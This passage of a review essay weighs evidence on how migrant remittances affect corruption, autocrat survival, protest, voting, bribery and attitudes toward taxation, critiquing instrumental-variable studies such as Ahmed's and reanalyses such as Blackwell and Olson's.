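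The distance term also has the wrong sign for his explanation. Ahmed argues that countries near Mecca gain most from Gulf booms, and those within 1,000 miles did receive more remittances than those over 3,000 miles away, 12.1% of GDP against 2.1%. But in the step where the instrument predicts remittances, the coefficient on the oil price times distance is positive, at 0.060, so a rise in the oil price adds more to remittances in countries farther away. Jordan is 765 miles from Mecca and Bangladesh is 3,212. If distance is in thousands of miles, as Ahmed's description suggests, its logarithm is −0.27 for Jordan and 1.17 for Bangladesh. A $10 rise in the oil price then raises Bangladesh's predicted remittances by 0.7% of GDP and lowers Jordan's by about 0.16% of GDP. The figures would change if distance were in miles, but Bangladesh would still gain more.

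In the version without country fixed effects, distance on its own has a negative coefficient, as Ahmed expected. But the positive term outweighs it once oil costs more than about $18 a barrel. Over most of the $15 to $49 price range he gives, his equation therefore predicts higher remittances for more distant Muslim countries, other things being equal.

An instrument only has to shift remittances one way or the other, so a wrong sign doesn't by itself make it invalid. The sign may even have an explanation. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, Gulf states pushed out many Jordanian, Palestinian and Yemeni workers and relied more on South Asians, so Bangladesh could have gained more than Jordan from later booms. But in that case the instrument partly reflects a diplomatic rupture that could have affected Jordan's politics directly. Nor would this explain the African countries. Most emigrants from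 Mali, Guinea and Niger went to other West African countries, and most from Morocco went to Western Europe, so a Gulf boom should do little to their remittances. When Ahmed dropped distance and used only the oil price and whether a country was Muslim, the F-statistic fell to 1.21, far too low to be useful.

The instrument also predicts foreign aid, because Gulf governments give more aid when oil is expensive. Ahmed finds it reassuring that aid also seems to raise corruption, since he believes foreign money in general corrupts weak states. But because the instrument shifts both remittances and aid, it's hard to know which raised corruption. His estimate for remittances is nearly unchanged when he controls for aid. That helps, but the control is a weak safeguard when the aid records are poor.

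### The money or the people who left

Both instruments also affect how many people emigrate, because a coastline makes it easier to leave and a Gulf boom creates jobs abroad. If the emigrants are the people who would have exposed theft or run an honest ministry, corruption could get worse even if they sent no money home.

Abdih and colleagues also consider the effects of emigration itself, citing research suggesting that the chance to emigrate encourages people to get more education, which might improve institutions. Ahmed examines whether emigration reduces pressure on the government because unhappy citizens leave. He finds only weak evidence for this, since his estimate barely changes when he controls for the number of antigovernment demonstrations. But that number wouldn't reflect the loss of people who hold the government accountable in other ways, such as auditors.

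To separate the two, researchers would need something that changes how much money arrives without changing how many people leave. Exchange rates sometimes do this. In the Asian financial crisis of 1997, the wages of Filipinos working abroad suddenly bought more pesos, and the size of the gain depended on where they worked. Neither Ahmed nor Abdih and colleagues had a change like that to study.

### What the corruption scores measure

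Nobody can count bribes across a hundred countries, so these studies rely on opinions about corruption. A team of experts sets the International Country Risk Guide's scores. The World Bank's scores combine many surveys and expert ratings, including the Guide's, so studies that use different scores partly rely on the same opinions.

Experts' corruption ratings may be influenced by things other than corruption. An expert who sees new houses, busy shops and a stable currency might assume that the government is improving, when the money came from relatives abroad. This could make remittances look good for governance, as in Islam and Lee's results. An expert could also mark a country down because so many of its people have left. Ahmed's scores cover patronage and nepotism as well as bribery, which suits his theory but leaves the experts more room for judgment.

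The way remittances are recorded could also make them look as if they reduce corruption. When a government becomes more honest and its banks work better, migrants may send money through banks instead of handing cash to a courier. Recorded remittances would then rise because the government had improved. Comparing each country with itself over time does not fix this, since recorded remittances and the quality of government would still change together.

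Islam and Lee's instruments may not fix it either. One of their methods, system GMM, which Lacheheb and colleagues also use, takes a country's earlier figures as instruments for its current ones. It can correct the bias that arises in ordinary fixed effects when last year's corruption affects this year's and the data cover few years. But it assumes that earlier remittances are unrelated to the other things now affecting corruption. A slow banking reform that began five years ago could violate that assumption by affecting both earlier remittances and current corruption.

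### Where the migrants went

The two sides may also be studying remittances from different kinds of countries. The Global Anticorruption Blog's *Money for Something* (2022) argues that migrants pass on political attitudes as well as money. Remittances are therefore likely to worsen corruption in Tajikistan, an autocracy whose migrants mostly work in Russia, but may reduce it in Haiti, which has many migrants in the United States. Maydom's *Migrant Remittances and Regime Stability* similarly argues that studies reach conflicting findings on whether remittances stabilize autocracies because they ignore where the migrants live.

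Ahmed's design is meant to isolate money from the Gulf monarchies, while the studies that find no harm combine money from all sources. This could explain part of the disagreement. But Tyburski's finding for India doesn't fit this explanation well, because states such as Kerala receive much of their remittances from the Gulf.

### Which findings hold up

Ahmed's estimate of 1.5 points looks unreliable. It is implausibly large for the countries that receive the most remittances, it comes from only eleven countries, and the instrument doesn't behave as his argument for using it implies. A small average effect is still possible. Taken at face value, his estimates with and without the instrument are both compatible with an effect of roughly 0.03 to 0.05 points for each 1% of GDP, so an extra 10% of GDP in remittances would add at most half a point. Ramkissoon and colleagues found no average effect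 in a more recent study of more countries, and there is little reason to expect more than a small one.

It is more plausible that remittances increase corruption in harsh autocracies. Ahmed also found, without the instrument, that they raise corruption more in more autocratic countries. He used the Polity score, which runs from −10 (most autocratic) to +10 (most democratic). He estimates that extra remittances worth 1% of GDP raise corruption by about 0.07 points in a country at −9, 0.02 in one at −4, like Jordan, and less than 0.01 in one at +6. The estimated effect is therefore small except under the most closed governments, and it could still reflect people fleeing governments that are getting worse. Tyburski's results point the same way, but Islam and Lee find the opposite, and Ramkissoon and colleagues find that democracy makes no difference.

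The finding that autocrats last longer is harder to judge. It relies on the dates governments fell rather than on corruption scores, and it appears even without an instrumental variable. But Ahmed's attempt to show cause uses the same oil booms, which brought autocrats foreign aid, brought their citizens remittances and let unhappy young people move abroad, so the effects of the three are hard to separate.

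## Do remittances help citizens stand up to those in power?

Ahmed found in 2012 that autocrats last longer when aid and remittances, counted together, are higher. The political scientists Abel Escribà-Folch, Covadonga Meseguer and Joseph Wright think that combining them hides their most important difference. Aid mostly goes to officials and strengthens them. Remittances go to families, and the three argue that this weakens dictators, because the money pays for opposition and frees voters from depending on handouts.

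Wright explained the reasoning in *Joseph Wright and Abel Escribà-Folch on Migration's Potential to Topple Dictatorships* (2022), a Democracy Paradox interview about their book *Migration and Democracy*. Many people in a dictatorship may be angry, but anger alone rarely produces a protest. Someone has to pay for food and for ways of spreading the word, and a family living on daily wages loses a day's pay by marching. Money from abroad helps cover these costs. Some migrants also fund opposition parties and civic groups directly.

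Remittances may weaken ruling parties' ability to buy turnout. Escribà-Folch says that paying committed opponents to switch sides is expensive, so parties mostly pay mild supporters to vote. They may offer cash or a job, or build a village clinic. People who receive remittances need these things less, so they may stay home on election day. If migrants pool their money to build the clinic themselves, villagers no longer need the government for it and may learn to organize without officials.

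The theory therefore predicts more protest among opponents and lower turnout among lukewarm supporters. Where a ruling party pays people to vote, low turnout may mean that the payments have stopped working rather than that voters are apathetic.

### When votes become too expensive

In Ahmed's model of vote buying, remittances raise the price of a vote. Pfutze (2008), in *Do Remittances Promote Democratization?*, had already built a similar model that also includes the ruling party's budget. The party taxes what people earn at home, buys the votes it needs and keeps the rest. It first buys the cheapest votes, those of families without migrants, who accept smaller payments because they have less money.

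Suppose a town has 100 families that each earn 100 and pay 30 in tax, so the party collects 3,000. It needs 60 votes. Each family dislikes voting for the party as much as losing 40% of its money, including the party's payment for its vote. A family with 70 left after tax therefore wants about 47 to vote for the party. The 60 votes cost 2,800, and the party keeps 200.

Now some families start to receive 20 each from abroad, which raises the price of their votes to 60. If 40 families receive it, nothing changes, because the party can buy all the votes it needs from the other 60. If 50 do, the party must buy 10 of the expensive votes and has only 67 left. If 60 do, the votes cost 3,067, more than the party collects. In Pfutze's model, the party can raise taxes, which delays the collapse but does not prevent it if remittances keep growing.

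If every family had earned 20 more at home instead, votes would also have become more expensive, but the party would have collected 3,600 and paid 3,360 for votes, leaving it with 240. Remittances hurt the party because it cannot tax them.

Abdih and colleagues started from the same fact and concluded that officials would divert more. The two models disagree because only Pfutze's includes voting. When officials don't need votes, they can more easily neglect a richer family, whereas in Pfutze's model they have to offer more to win its support.

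### Mexican towns and the party that ran them

Pfutze tested his model on Mexico, where the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) had governed for seven decades. It lost the presidency in 2000 but still ran more than two thirds of the country's municipalities. In the local elections of 2000 to 2002, the PRI lost only 35% of the towns it ran, while opposition parties lost 45% of theirs to the PRI. Pfutze takes this as a sign that the PRI's towns were not yet fully competitive.

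Among towns run by the PRI, those that voted it out received about 50% more money per household from abroad than those that kept it. Among towns already run by the opposition, the difference was 8%, too small to distinguish from zero. Using an instrumental variable, Pfutze estimates that moving from the first to the third quartile of remittances raised the probability of an opposition win by more than 15% in towns run by the PRI.

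Pfutze found little sign that remittances either hurt opposition mayors or helped them keep their jobs, which suggests that the money mattered where the PRI still had a system of handouts to break. If outside money simply made people restless, it should have hurt opposition mayors as well as PRI mayors. If migrants had spread a dislike of the PRI, it should have helped opposition mayors stay in office. However, the opposition ran far fewer towns, so a modest effect there would be hard to detect.

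Migrants also took part in Mexican politics directly. Pfutze notes that a Chicago federation of migrants from the state of Zacatecas reportedly played a big role in electing opposition candidates at home, and that the PRI courted migrants too, for example through a center in New York called Casa Puebla. Some of the apparent effect of remittances may come from this campaigning.

Tyburski first reported in 2012 that Mexican states with more remittances tended to have less corruption. This fits Pfutze's account, but it doesn't show that independent voters were the reason, because migrants may have sent more money to states where they trusted officials not to steal it.

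### Elections and protest in dictatorships

In *Remittances and democratization* (2015), Escribà-Folch, Meseguer and Wright reasoned that remittances should do little harm to a ruler who stays in power by paying 1,000 officers, but should seriously threaten a ruling party that spreads jobs and clinics across the population in return for votes, because people who receive money from abroad need those benefits less. Consistent with this, they found that remittances made a transition to democracy more likely, mainly in dictatorships run by such parties. This may explain part of the disagreement with Ahmed, whose theory is about rulers who need few supporters.

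Their book also reports that when remittances are higher, ruling parties in dictatorships win fewer votes and turnout is lower. In African surveys, remittances reduced voting mainly among poor people in swing districts, where ruling parties try hardest to buy turnout. General apathy would probably not be concentrated there. The book finds no sign that remittances raise autocrats' revenue, change their spending or increase repression. That counts against Ahmed's claim that governments cut public services and spend the savings on patronage, although such data might not show small cuts.

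In *Remittances and Protest in Dictatorships* (2018), the three authors found that remittances made protest against the government more likely in autocracies but not in democracies, using data from 102 countries between 1976 and 2010. In 2008 data on individuals in eight autocracies in sub-Saharan Africa, people who received remittances were more likely to protest, but only in districts that leaned toward the opposition. Their theory predicts this, because money should help people act on a grievance they already have.

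The timing of remittances makes the comparison between countries harder to interpret. Wright says that migrants send more when the economy at home is doing badly and around elections. People also have more reason to protest at those times, so protest and remittances could rise together without one causing the other. The study controls for both growth and elections, which helps only if the controls capture how much each matters.

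Wright's examples of success also come from places where rulers lost power. *Migrant remittances* (Salcedo, 2025) reports a talk in which Wright pointed to Mexico in 2000 and to Burkina Faso, where protests forced out President Blaise Compaoré in 2014. But in Tajikistan, which receives more remittances relative to GDP than any other country, one man held power for more than three decades.

### A difference that mostly disappears

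The finding that remittances increase protest only in autocracies depends on a statistical choice. Researchers often add a single term to the regression that lets the effect of remittances differ between autocracies and democracies, while assuming that everything else in the regression, such as elections, has the same effect in both.

Blackwell and Olson (2021), in *Reducing Model Misspecification and Bias in the Estimation of Interactions*, explain how this can mislead. Suppose elections often set off protests in autocracies but rarely do in democracies, and migrants send more money home at election time. A regression that gives elections the same effect on protest everywhere will underestimate the protests they cause in autocracies, and may attribute the rest to remittances.

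Blackwell and Olson reanalyzed the 2018 data in two other ways. In one, they let every control, including each country's usual level of protest, differ between democracies and autocracies, which is flexible but imprecise. In the other, they used a machine-learning method to keep only the differences that seemed to matter. *Estimating Interactions with Post-double Selection*, the guide to Blackwell's software package inters, gives the results. The table shows how much protest rises, in standard deviations, when remittances rise about 2.7-fold (one unit on a logarithmic scale).

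| Method | Democracies | Autocracies | Difference | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only remittances can vary | 0.000 | 0.063 | 0.062 | 0.023 |
| Everything can vary | 0.064 | 0.075 | 0.011 | 0.043 |
| Machine-learning selection | 0.032 | 0.047 | 0.015 | 0.013 |

With both alternative methods, the estimate for autocracies stays in the same range, but remittances are associated with more protest in democracies too, and the difference between democracies and autocracies is no longer distinguishable from zero. There is still evidence that remittances go with more protest under autocrats, but the evidence that democracies are different is much weaker.

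This weakens the explanation as well as the result. Escribà-Folch and his coauthors argued that money matters in autocracies because opponents there have few resources and few official ways to be heard. If protest also rises with remittances in democracies, the money may simply make it easier for people to protest, which takes time and money.

The effect is also small. In the machine-learning estimate, doubling remittances to an autocracy is associated with an increase in protest of about 0.03 standard deviations, and a tenfold increase in remittances with about 0.11. Remittances could still matter when a government is already close to falling, but they are unlikely to be a leading cause of protest.

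### Voting less and complaining more

Some studies of individuals have found that remittances increase political participation, while others have found that they reduce it, as Maydom notes in *Remittances and Political Participation in the Middle East and North Africa*. One reason may be that the effect depends on the type of participation. *Another resource curse?* (Dionne, Inman and Montinola, 2014), the first of these studies to compare individuals across several countries, used survey answers from 27,713 people in 20 countries in sub-Saharan Africa. It found that receiving remittances reduced the odds of voting by 17% but raised the odds of contacting a government official by 15% and of protesting by 16%.

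These are changes in odds, so the differences in behavior are smaller than they sound. If 70% of people without remittances vote, about 66% of recipients do. If 10% of people without remittances protest, about 11.4% of recipients do.

Dionne and colleagues think recipients are making a reasonable calculation. A single vote has almost no chance of changing anything, and many people vote in return for small benefits that recipients can now buy for themselves. Contacting an official takes more effort, but it is more likely to produce something useful. They cite later work by Pfutze, which found that in Mexico the effect of remittances on voting depended on how strong clientelism was.

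Whether this helps accountability depends on what people ask officials for. Asking a councilor to find a nephew a job, for example, does not hold anyone to account. Scholten's *Investing in Voice* offers some evidence that recipients do more than ask for favors. In a later round of the same African survey, they were more likely than otherwise similar people without remittances to join others in making demands of the government, to contact politicians and to demonstrate. The pattern held in both more and less democratic countries. Remittances may not be the cause, though, because a family bold enough to send a son abroad may also be bold enough to confront a politician.

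Scholten's explanation also suggests that remittances don't fully shield families from bad government. They can pay for an alternative to a bad school, but they can also give a family more to lose from corruption and economic mismanagement. A family that spends its remittances on a daughter's education needs the economy to produce a job for her when she graduates. A family that receives dollars cares about the exchange rate, and one that saves in a bank cares whether the bank is sound.

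### When people feel less need to complain

Remittances can also make a government look better than it is. Suppose a drought halves the income of two neighbors, and one has a son abroad who sends extra money to make up for it. The neighbor without a son abroad may blame the government for providing no relief, while the other, who has suffered less, may not. Because migrants send more when times are hard at home, remittances reduce the hardship that leads voters to punish a government.

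Some recipients even credit the government for money that their relatives sent. *Remittances and Protests against Crime in Mexico* (Ley, Ibarra-Olivo and Meseguer, 2022) cites research by Katerina Tertytchnaya and colleagues that found this kind of mistake, which can raise approval of the government. This finding supports Ahmed's view that people who feel richer are more likely to vote for the incumbent, and it is evidence against the idea that outside income frees voters to judge a government on its merits.

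Ley and colleagues studied a case where both effects seem to occur. President Felipe Calderón sent the Mexican military against drug cartels in 2006, and violence spread. Between 2006 and 2012, civilians organized more than a thousand protests against crime and the state's failure to stop it. Protesting was dangerous because it could anger both the criminals and the officials who protected them. About half the campaigns grew out of informal networks, mainly new victims and their relatives, who had never protested before.

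Ley and colleagues argue that remittances gave such people time and money to organize, but that families who received a lot of money had less reason to, since they could, for example, move to a safer neighborhood. Using an instrumental variable, they found that protest became more likely as remittances rose from low to moderate levels, and that the effect faded at higher levels. They describe this fading both as a fall in protest and as a slower increase. A fall would mean that large sums make people withdraw, while a slower increase would mean only that each extra dollar matters less.

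Mexico was a democracy in those years, so these protests also support Blackwell and Olson's doubts that remittances raise protest only under autocrats.

### Leaving and speaking up

This debate uses terms from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with a government can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it, which he called voice. If the unhappiest people leave, fewer remain to complain. Emigration is therefore commonly seen as a safety valve, which explains why some autocrats are glad to see young, frustrated men go. Hirschman also saw that exit and voice could reinforce each other, since a government may listen more carefully to people who could leave.

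Migration usually splits a family, so it combines exit and voice. A son might leave while his parents and sisters stay behind and receive the money he sends. Scholten argues that these relatives can still use their voice, and Escribà-Folch, Meseguer and Wright go further, arguing that the son's money funds it.

Both can be right, but then the overall effect of emigration is less clear than the effect of the money. Suppose 100 young people leave a town, and 10 of them would have organized protests. Their remittances might lead six of their relatives to protest. The money has increased protest, but the town still has four fewer protesters than if nobody had left. The 2018 study controls for net migration, so it estimates the effect of more money for a given amount of migration. That is the relevant effect for judging what outside income does, but it does not show that emigration as a whole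 weakens dictators.

### Money or ideas

A migrant in Chicago or Paris may tell his family about courts that work and mayors who lose elections. The sociologist Peggy Levitt called the ideas and habits that migrants pass on "social remittances". Since the same migrants often send both money and ideas, an effect that seems to come from one could come from the other. This is similar to the earlier suggestion that remittances from Russia and from the United States might affect corruption differently.

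Wright accepts that migrants may send home ideas as well as money, but he says this is hard to measure and thinks the money alone would be enough. Political scientists also dispute how much most migrants learn about democracy abroad. Pfutze cites an objection by Gary Goodman and Jonathan Hiskey that most immigrant communities have little contact with the host country's democratic institutions. For example, a migrant who works 60 hours a week on a building site and cannot vote may not learn much about elections.

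The evidence on voting suggests that remittances affect turnout through the money itself more than through ideas migrants pass on. If migrants mainly passed on enthusiasm for democracy, their relatives should vote more, but Dionne and colleagues found that they vote less. Ideas also don't easily explain why the drop in turnout is concentrated among poor people in swing districts. It is harder to tell whether money or ideas lead people to protest. A woman in an opposition district might march because her brother told her that people abroad march without being shot, and not because of the money he sends. It would help to compare families whose remittances suddenly grew because of exchange rates with families who talked to their relatives abroad just as often but whose remittances did not change.

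### Pressure that bypasses elections

Standing up to a government does not always make it more accountable. Mexico's protesters against crime wanted the state to do its job, but some remittance recipients in Latin America's democracies seem willing to go outside the rules. *Migrant money and political unrest* finds that recipients there are no more supportive of peaceful, legal protest than other people, but are more likely to approve of citizens acting outside formal institutions. Acevedo's *Do Remittances Contribute to Presidential Instability in Latin America?* finds that recipients are also more tolerant of military coups when corruption or crime is high, and that remittances increase the risk that a president will be removed early.

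Removing a corrupt president early can be a form of accountability if courts or a legislature do it for good reason. But a military coup installs a government that voters can't punish in place of one they could. So the evidence better supports the claim that remittances weaken rulers than the claim that they promote democracy, particularly in countries that are already democratic.

### Independence or indifference

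Outside income seems most likely to make people independent where a government has been using their poverty to control them. A family that relies on the ruling party for food or a job risks losing both if it stays home on election day. With money from abroad, it can take that risk. This is the best explanation for the results in Mexican towns and African swing districts. The source of the money matters as well as the amount, because a party broker can't threaten to stop a transfer from a relative abroad.

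People are more likely to use this independence against officials when there is already an opposition to join. In the eight African autocracies, remittances did not increase protest in districts loyal to the government. Someone there who needs the government less may stop voting. The ruling party then loses some support, but this gives officials no reason to fix the clinic.

Families are more likely to become indifferent to poor public services when they can pay for private ones. Suppose a family receives $50 a month from abroad. It can turn down the ruling party's food parcels but still needs the public clinic, so it has both the freedom and a reason to complain about it. At $500 a month, the family may go to a private doctor instead. If such families leave, the public clinic loses its best-off patients, who might have been the hardest for officials to ignore.

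## Do people who receive remittances still pay taxes and demand public services?

In African surveys, people who depend on remittances have slightly more contact with officials than others do, and they pay more bribes. This is evidence against the idea that remittances harm government by letting families buy their own services, because recipients would then deal with public offices less and care less about how they work.

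*Migration, remittances and petty corruption in Africa* (2026), an article in *International Studies Quarterly*, offers an explanation. Private schools and clinics are scarce in many parts of Africa, so recipients cannot easily replace what the government provides. Instead, they use the money to seek preferential access to public services, which exposes them to officials who take bribes. The article argues that recipients then see the government as more corrupt and become less willing to pay tax.

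In Abdih and colleagues' model, remittances give officials no new reason to neglect a service that families cannot buy privately. But the model does not include bribes. Suppose 40 people come to a public clinic that can treat 20 a day, and a woman whose brother sends her money from Italy pays the nurse $3 to go to the front. The nurse would lose this income if the clinic hired enough staff to treat everyone. So remittances could give officials a reason to keep a service scarce even where there is no private alternative, and families without money from abroad would wait longer.

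### Contact, bribes and blame

*Remittances and corruption perceptions in Africa* (Yeandle and Doyle, 2023) contains an earlier version of this argument. It uses the 2016–2018 round of Afrobarometer, the survey Dionne and colleagues used for their results on voting and protest. Interviewers asked between 1,200 and 2,400 people in each of 34 countries how much they depended on money from relatives or friends abroad. Earlier rounds covered only how often the money came.

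Within the same country, people who depended more on remittances had more contact with public schools, utilities and the offices that issue documents, though not with clinics. This suggests that they had not abandoned public services for private ones. Among people who had contact with a service, those who depended on remittances also paid bribes more often. The pattern was strongest among the poorest recipients, perhaps because richer people already had decent access and so had less to gain from paying bribes.

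These differences are small. An increase of one standard deviation in dependence on remittances went with a rise of about 1% in the chance of contact and only 0.015 standard deviations in perceived corruption among officials. Paying a bribe went with a much larger difference in perceived corruption, of 0.15 to 0.20 standard deviations. When Yeandle and Doyle compared people who had paid similar bribes, dependence on remittances made little or no difference to their views. This fits the argument but doesn't prove it, since people who have to pay bribes might, for instance, ask relatives abroad for help with the cost.

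The bribes seem to have helped little. Recipients went without medicine, clean water, cooking fuel or food about as often as other people, and people who had paid bribes went without more often than people who had not. Yeandle and Doyle suggest that officials may take the money and deliver nothing, or that paying raises expectations. People who are short of water are also probably more likely to pay bribes for it, in which case the comparison is weak evidence about whether bribes work.

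Recipients' lower opinion of government mainly concerned courts and local government officials. Yeandle and Doyle found no clear effect on views of presidents, members of parliament or local councillors. If this pattern is real, it is bad for accountability, because voters can't remove local government officials as they can councillors. However, the estimates for politicians also leaned toward more perceived corruption, and were too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

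### Asking about bribes without asking for a confession

People may not admit to an interviewer that they have paid a bribe. Yeandle and Doyle recommended list experiments to get around this, and the 2026 article includes one in Ghana.

In a list experiment, researchers randomly divide people into two groups. One group might see a list of four harmless activities, and the other the same four plus paying a bribe. Interviewers ask each person how many of the activities they have done, but not which ones, so an individual answer usually doesn't reveal whether that person has paid a bribe. If the first group averages 1.8 and the second 2.0, the difference implies that about 20% have paid a bribe. Researchers can do this calculation separately for people who do and don't receive remittances and compare the results.

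The drawback is imprecision. With 1,000 people in each group, and answers whose standard deviation is 1, the 20% would have a margin of error of about 9 points either way. A comparison between recipients and everyone else is even less precise. Researchers with noisy data can easily find a pattern if they search long enough, so it helps that the team preregistered the Ghana experiment, recording their plans in advance.

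The experiment randomly assigns which list a person sees, but not who has a relative abroad. It can therefore reduce dishonest answers, but it leaves open whether remittances cause the bribes. Families that can get a son to Europe may already have been better at working the system, for instance to arrange his passport.

The team also held in-depth focus groups with recipients. These can help show who initiates a bribe, which Yeandle and Doyle could not determine from survey data. A recipient may offer one to get ahead of her neighbors, or an official who knows about her brother in Italy may demand one for something she is entitled to. The 2026 article emphasizes recipients' own search for preferential access. In either case the official gets a share of the remittance, whereas the formal model assumed that officials could reach this money only indirectly.

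### Officials ask, but people don't always pay

In *Remittance Receivers as Targets for Corruption in Latin America*, Wong, Merkle and Siegel (2024) found, using household data from 20 countries, that officials were about 15 percentage points more likely to ask migrant households for a bribe than other households. An instrumental variable analysis also supported this finding. They warn that these requests may discourage migrants from sending money.

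In a 2017 study of the former Yugoslav states, described by Yeandle and Doyle, Artjoms Ivlevs and Roswitha King found that officials asked remittance recipients for bribes more often, but people with family abroad who received remittances were less likely to pay and less tolerant of bribery. In Moldova, Höckel, Santos Silva and Stöhr found in 2018 that households with migrants made fewer informal payments to teachers. Both studies attribute their findings to attitudes that migrants picked up abroad. The Moldovan households may also have made fewer payments because parents working abroad rarely met the teachers.

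In *Remittances and bribery in Africa*, Konte and Ndubuisi (2020) tested whether money makes people more able to afford bribes and whether attitudes make them less willing to pay. The working-paper version reports that Africans are more likely to pay bribes in countries where remittances are a larger share of GDP, but that the link is weaker where the government controls corruption well. People are also less likely to pay in countries with many emigrants in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Konte and Ndubuisi say they need more data to be confident about the role of attitudes, and countries whose emigrants reach Europe or North America differ in other ways too. Still, the two effects could explain why remittances go with more bribes in Africa as a whole and fewer in Moldova.

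### Paying the state without supporting taxes

People who pay officials for each thing they need may see little point in paying for government in general. *Migrants' remittances, the fiscal contract and tax attitudes* (2023) found this pattern in surveys from Africa and Latin America. López García and Maydom argue that recipients develop a transactional relationship with the state. Recipients pay license fees, taxes and bribes to protect what they bought with remittances, but are less willing to support general taxation and more likely to approve of tax evasion.

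Doyle (2015), in *Remittances and Social Spending*, instead attributes the loss of support to remittances acting as insurance. A family that can count on a relative abroad has less to fear from losing a job, so it feels less need for public insurance and the taxes that fund it.

The supplement to *Remittances and Social Spending* analyzes a 2009 poll of about 19,000 Latin Americans. The odds of calling tax evasion justifiable were about 1.7 times as high for remittance recipients as for non-recipients. For example, if 30% of non-recipients held that view, about 43% of recipients would. Recipients were also more likely to think their country's income distribution was fair.

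The insurance explanation predicts that remittances should matter most to people who are worried about unemployment. Views on fairness fit this prediction well. Among people without remittances, those who feared losing their jobs were less likely to think the distribution fair, but among recipients that fear made almost no difference. For views on tax evasion, the extra effect among worried people was small enough to be due to chance. So insurance may well explain why recipients object less to inequality, but it explains their attitude to taxes less convincingly.

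### Less spending, or less need for it

Doyle's main result is that higher remittances were associated with lower government spending on social welfare transfers in 18 Latin American countries between 1990 and 2009. Abdih and colleagues predicted a similar pattern, but Doyle attributes it to lower demand rather than theft. Officials cut benefits, or fail to expand them, because fewer people ask for them. A government that spends less for this reason is arguably responding to its citizens.

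Causation could also run partly the other way. *The political economy of remittances*, a 2010 dissertation on Mexico, estimates that migrants sent home about $2.5 million more for every $10 million that the Mexican government cut from social programs, replacing only about a quarter of the lost money. They also sent more to families that received no benefits. These results suggest that cuts can increase remittances, in which case remittances and social spending would move in opposite directions even if recipients' views of the welfare state never changed.

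Public services need not all shrink when welfare transfers fall. There is evidence that remittances are associated with higher government spending on education and health in more democratic countries, and that this association weakens as countries become more autocratic. This pattern fits the contact data better than a general retreat from the state would. A family that receives enough money to keep a daughter in school may need the public school more than it did when she was working.

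### Where services are good

*Remittance dependence, support for taxation and quality of public services in Africa* (Konte and Ndubuisi, 2023) uses the same Afrobarometer round as Yeandle and Doyle to test whether remittances affect everyone's support for taxation in the same way, since average effects can hide large differences between people. About 21% of respondents said they depended on remittances, ranging from 5% in Kenya to 47% in the Gambia. About three quarters of all respondents agreed that people must pay the taxes they owe.

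Konte and Ndubuisi used a method that searches for hidden groups of people within which remittances, education, poverty and other factors have the same relationship to support for taxes. It gives each person a probability of belonging to each group. They tried models with up to seven groups, and the model with two fitted the data best.

In the larger group, people who depended on remittances supported taxation as much as anyone else. In the smaller group, which the article gives as 32% of people in one passage and 38% in another, dependence reduced the odds of support by about 10%. If 75% of people without remittances in this group agreed that citizens must pay taxes, about 73% of recipients would. Averaged across both groups, support falls by less than one percentage point.

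The odds of belonging to the smaller group were about a third lower for people who thought their government handled at least one of four services well: health, education, electricity, or water and sanitation. The most obvious explanation is that recipients turn against taxes when they get little for them and can pay for something else, but a survey taken at one time can't rule out that people who like the president both praise the clinics and endorse taxes. The study also measures what people think of the services rather than their quality.

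### Where government is close

The question about whether people must pay their taxes leaves out what they get in return. *When Governments Deliver* (López García, 2025) instead uses a question from the AmericasBarometer, a survey covering Latin America and the Caribbean. Between 2004 and 2012, the survey asked people whether they would pay more tax to their municipality for better services, or thought it wouldn't be worth it. About 23% were willing to pay more. López García weighted the people without remittances to match recipients in age, sex, schooling, employment, wealth and whether they lived in a town. Recipients were 2.9 percentage points more likely to be willing to pay, a gap nearly as large as the one between people with a high school education and people with none.

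She argues that recipients can see what local taxes buy. In much of the region, the national government provides health care and pensions mainly to people who pay income tax or social contributions, which recipients often don't. They pay national sales taxes but get little in return, while local street lights and garbage collection serve everyone. Recipients also have little reason to defend welfare programs that exclude them, which may help explain Doyle's result.

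Recipients were also more involved locally, according to *When Governments Deliver*. They were 2% to 3% more likely to ask local officials for help and to go to town hall meetings, and 4.8% more likely to help improve their community, for example by donating money or labor. They trusted local government slightly more. But they were 1.7% less likely to vote in presidential elections, which matches the African finding that recipients vote less and contact officials more. The survey can't show whether the town hall meetings changed anything.

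López García found no significant difference between recipients and others in willingness to pay more for public education or health care. But those questions went to far fewer people, in 2012–2016, which weakens the contrast with national government.

| Would pay more tax for better | Extra willingness among recipients (percentage points) | Standard error | People in the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
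| Municipal services | 2.9 | 0.7 | 43,664 |
| Public education | 4.6 | 2.6 | 10,601 |
| Public health care | 3.4 | 2.6 | 10,681 |

These are the estimates before López García adds further controls. The two for national services are larger than the one for local services. They shrink to between 0.6 and 3.1 points when she controls for factors such as income and satisfaction with services, but a difference of 2.9 points is still well within their margins of error. It is also unclear from the questions which level of government would collect the tax. So there is decent evidence that recipients would pay more for better local services, but little evidence either way about national ones.

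Bribery had less effect than the African research would suggest. People whom municipal officials had asked for a bribe were as willing as others to pay more local tax. Willingness to pay a hypothetical tax is weak evidence that people would pay a real one. But *When Governments Deliver* also cites survey evidence from sub-Saharan Africa that households receiving remittances more often report paying property taxes, license fees and other local charges. That makes sense if remittances pay for the houses and shops that local governments tax.

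### Where the tax has a purpose

A Mexican experiment tested whether people's support for a tax depends on what it is for. López García, Berens and Maydom (2023), in *Emigration, Social Remittances and Fiscal Policy Preferences*, surveyed about 2,400 Mexicans online in December 2021, half of whom had close relatives who had left their household for the United States. Each person rated, on a five-point scale, how far they agreed with paying more tax to increase public spending. The researchers randomly varied the tax (income tax, value-added tax or unspecified) and its purpose (health care, infrastructure, security or public policy in general). Most people opposed paying more, whatever the tax or its purpose, and 19% agreed.

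Households with a returned migrant were an exception. When the money was for health care, their support was 0.32 points above the average across all versions. López García and colleagues had proposed that households might see Mexican services as a waste of money if their relatives had used good American ones, or value Mexican services more if American programs had shut their relatives out. The results favor the second explanation. Support for a health care tax rose among households whose migrants had lived in states that make legal immigrants wait five years for Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, but did not clearly rise among households with migrants in other states.

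Money from abroad made no difference to these reactions. López García and colleagues cite an estimate that Mexican households with remittances devote 44% more of their budget to health care than other households do. Yet recipients responded no less than others to the promise of public health spending, which suggests that buying care privately hadn't made them indifferent to public care. *Financial remittances, trans-border conversations, and the state* (Meseguer, Lavezzolo and Aparicio, 2016) compared the effects of money and of conversations with relatives abroad. According to López García and colleagues, it found that people who had such conversations wanted the state to do more to create jobs and reduce inequality.

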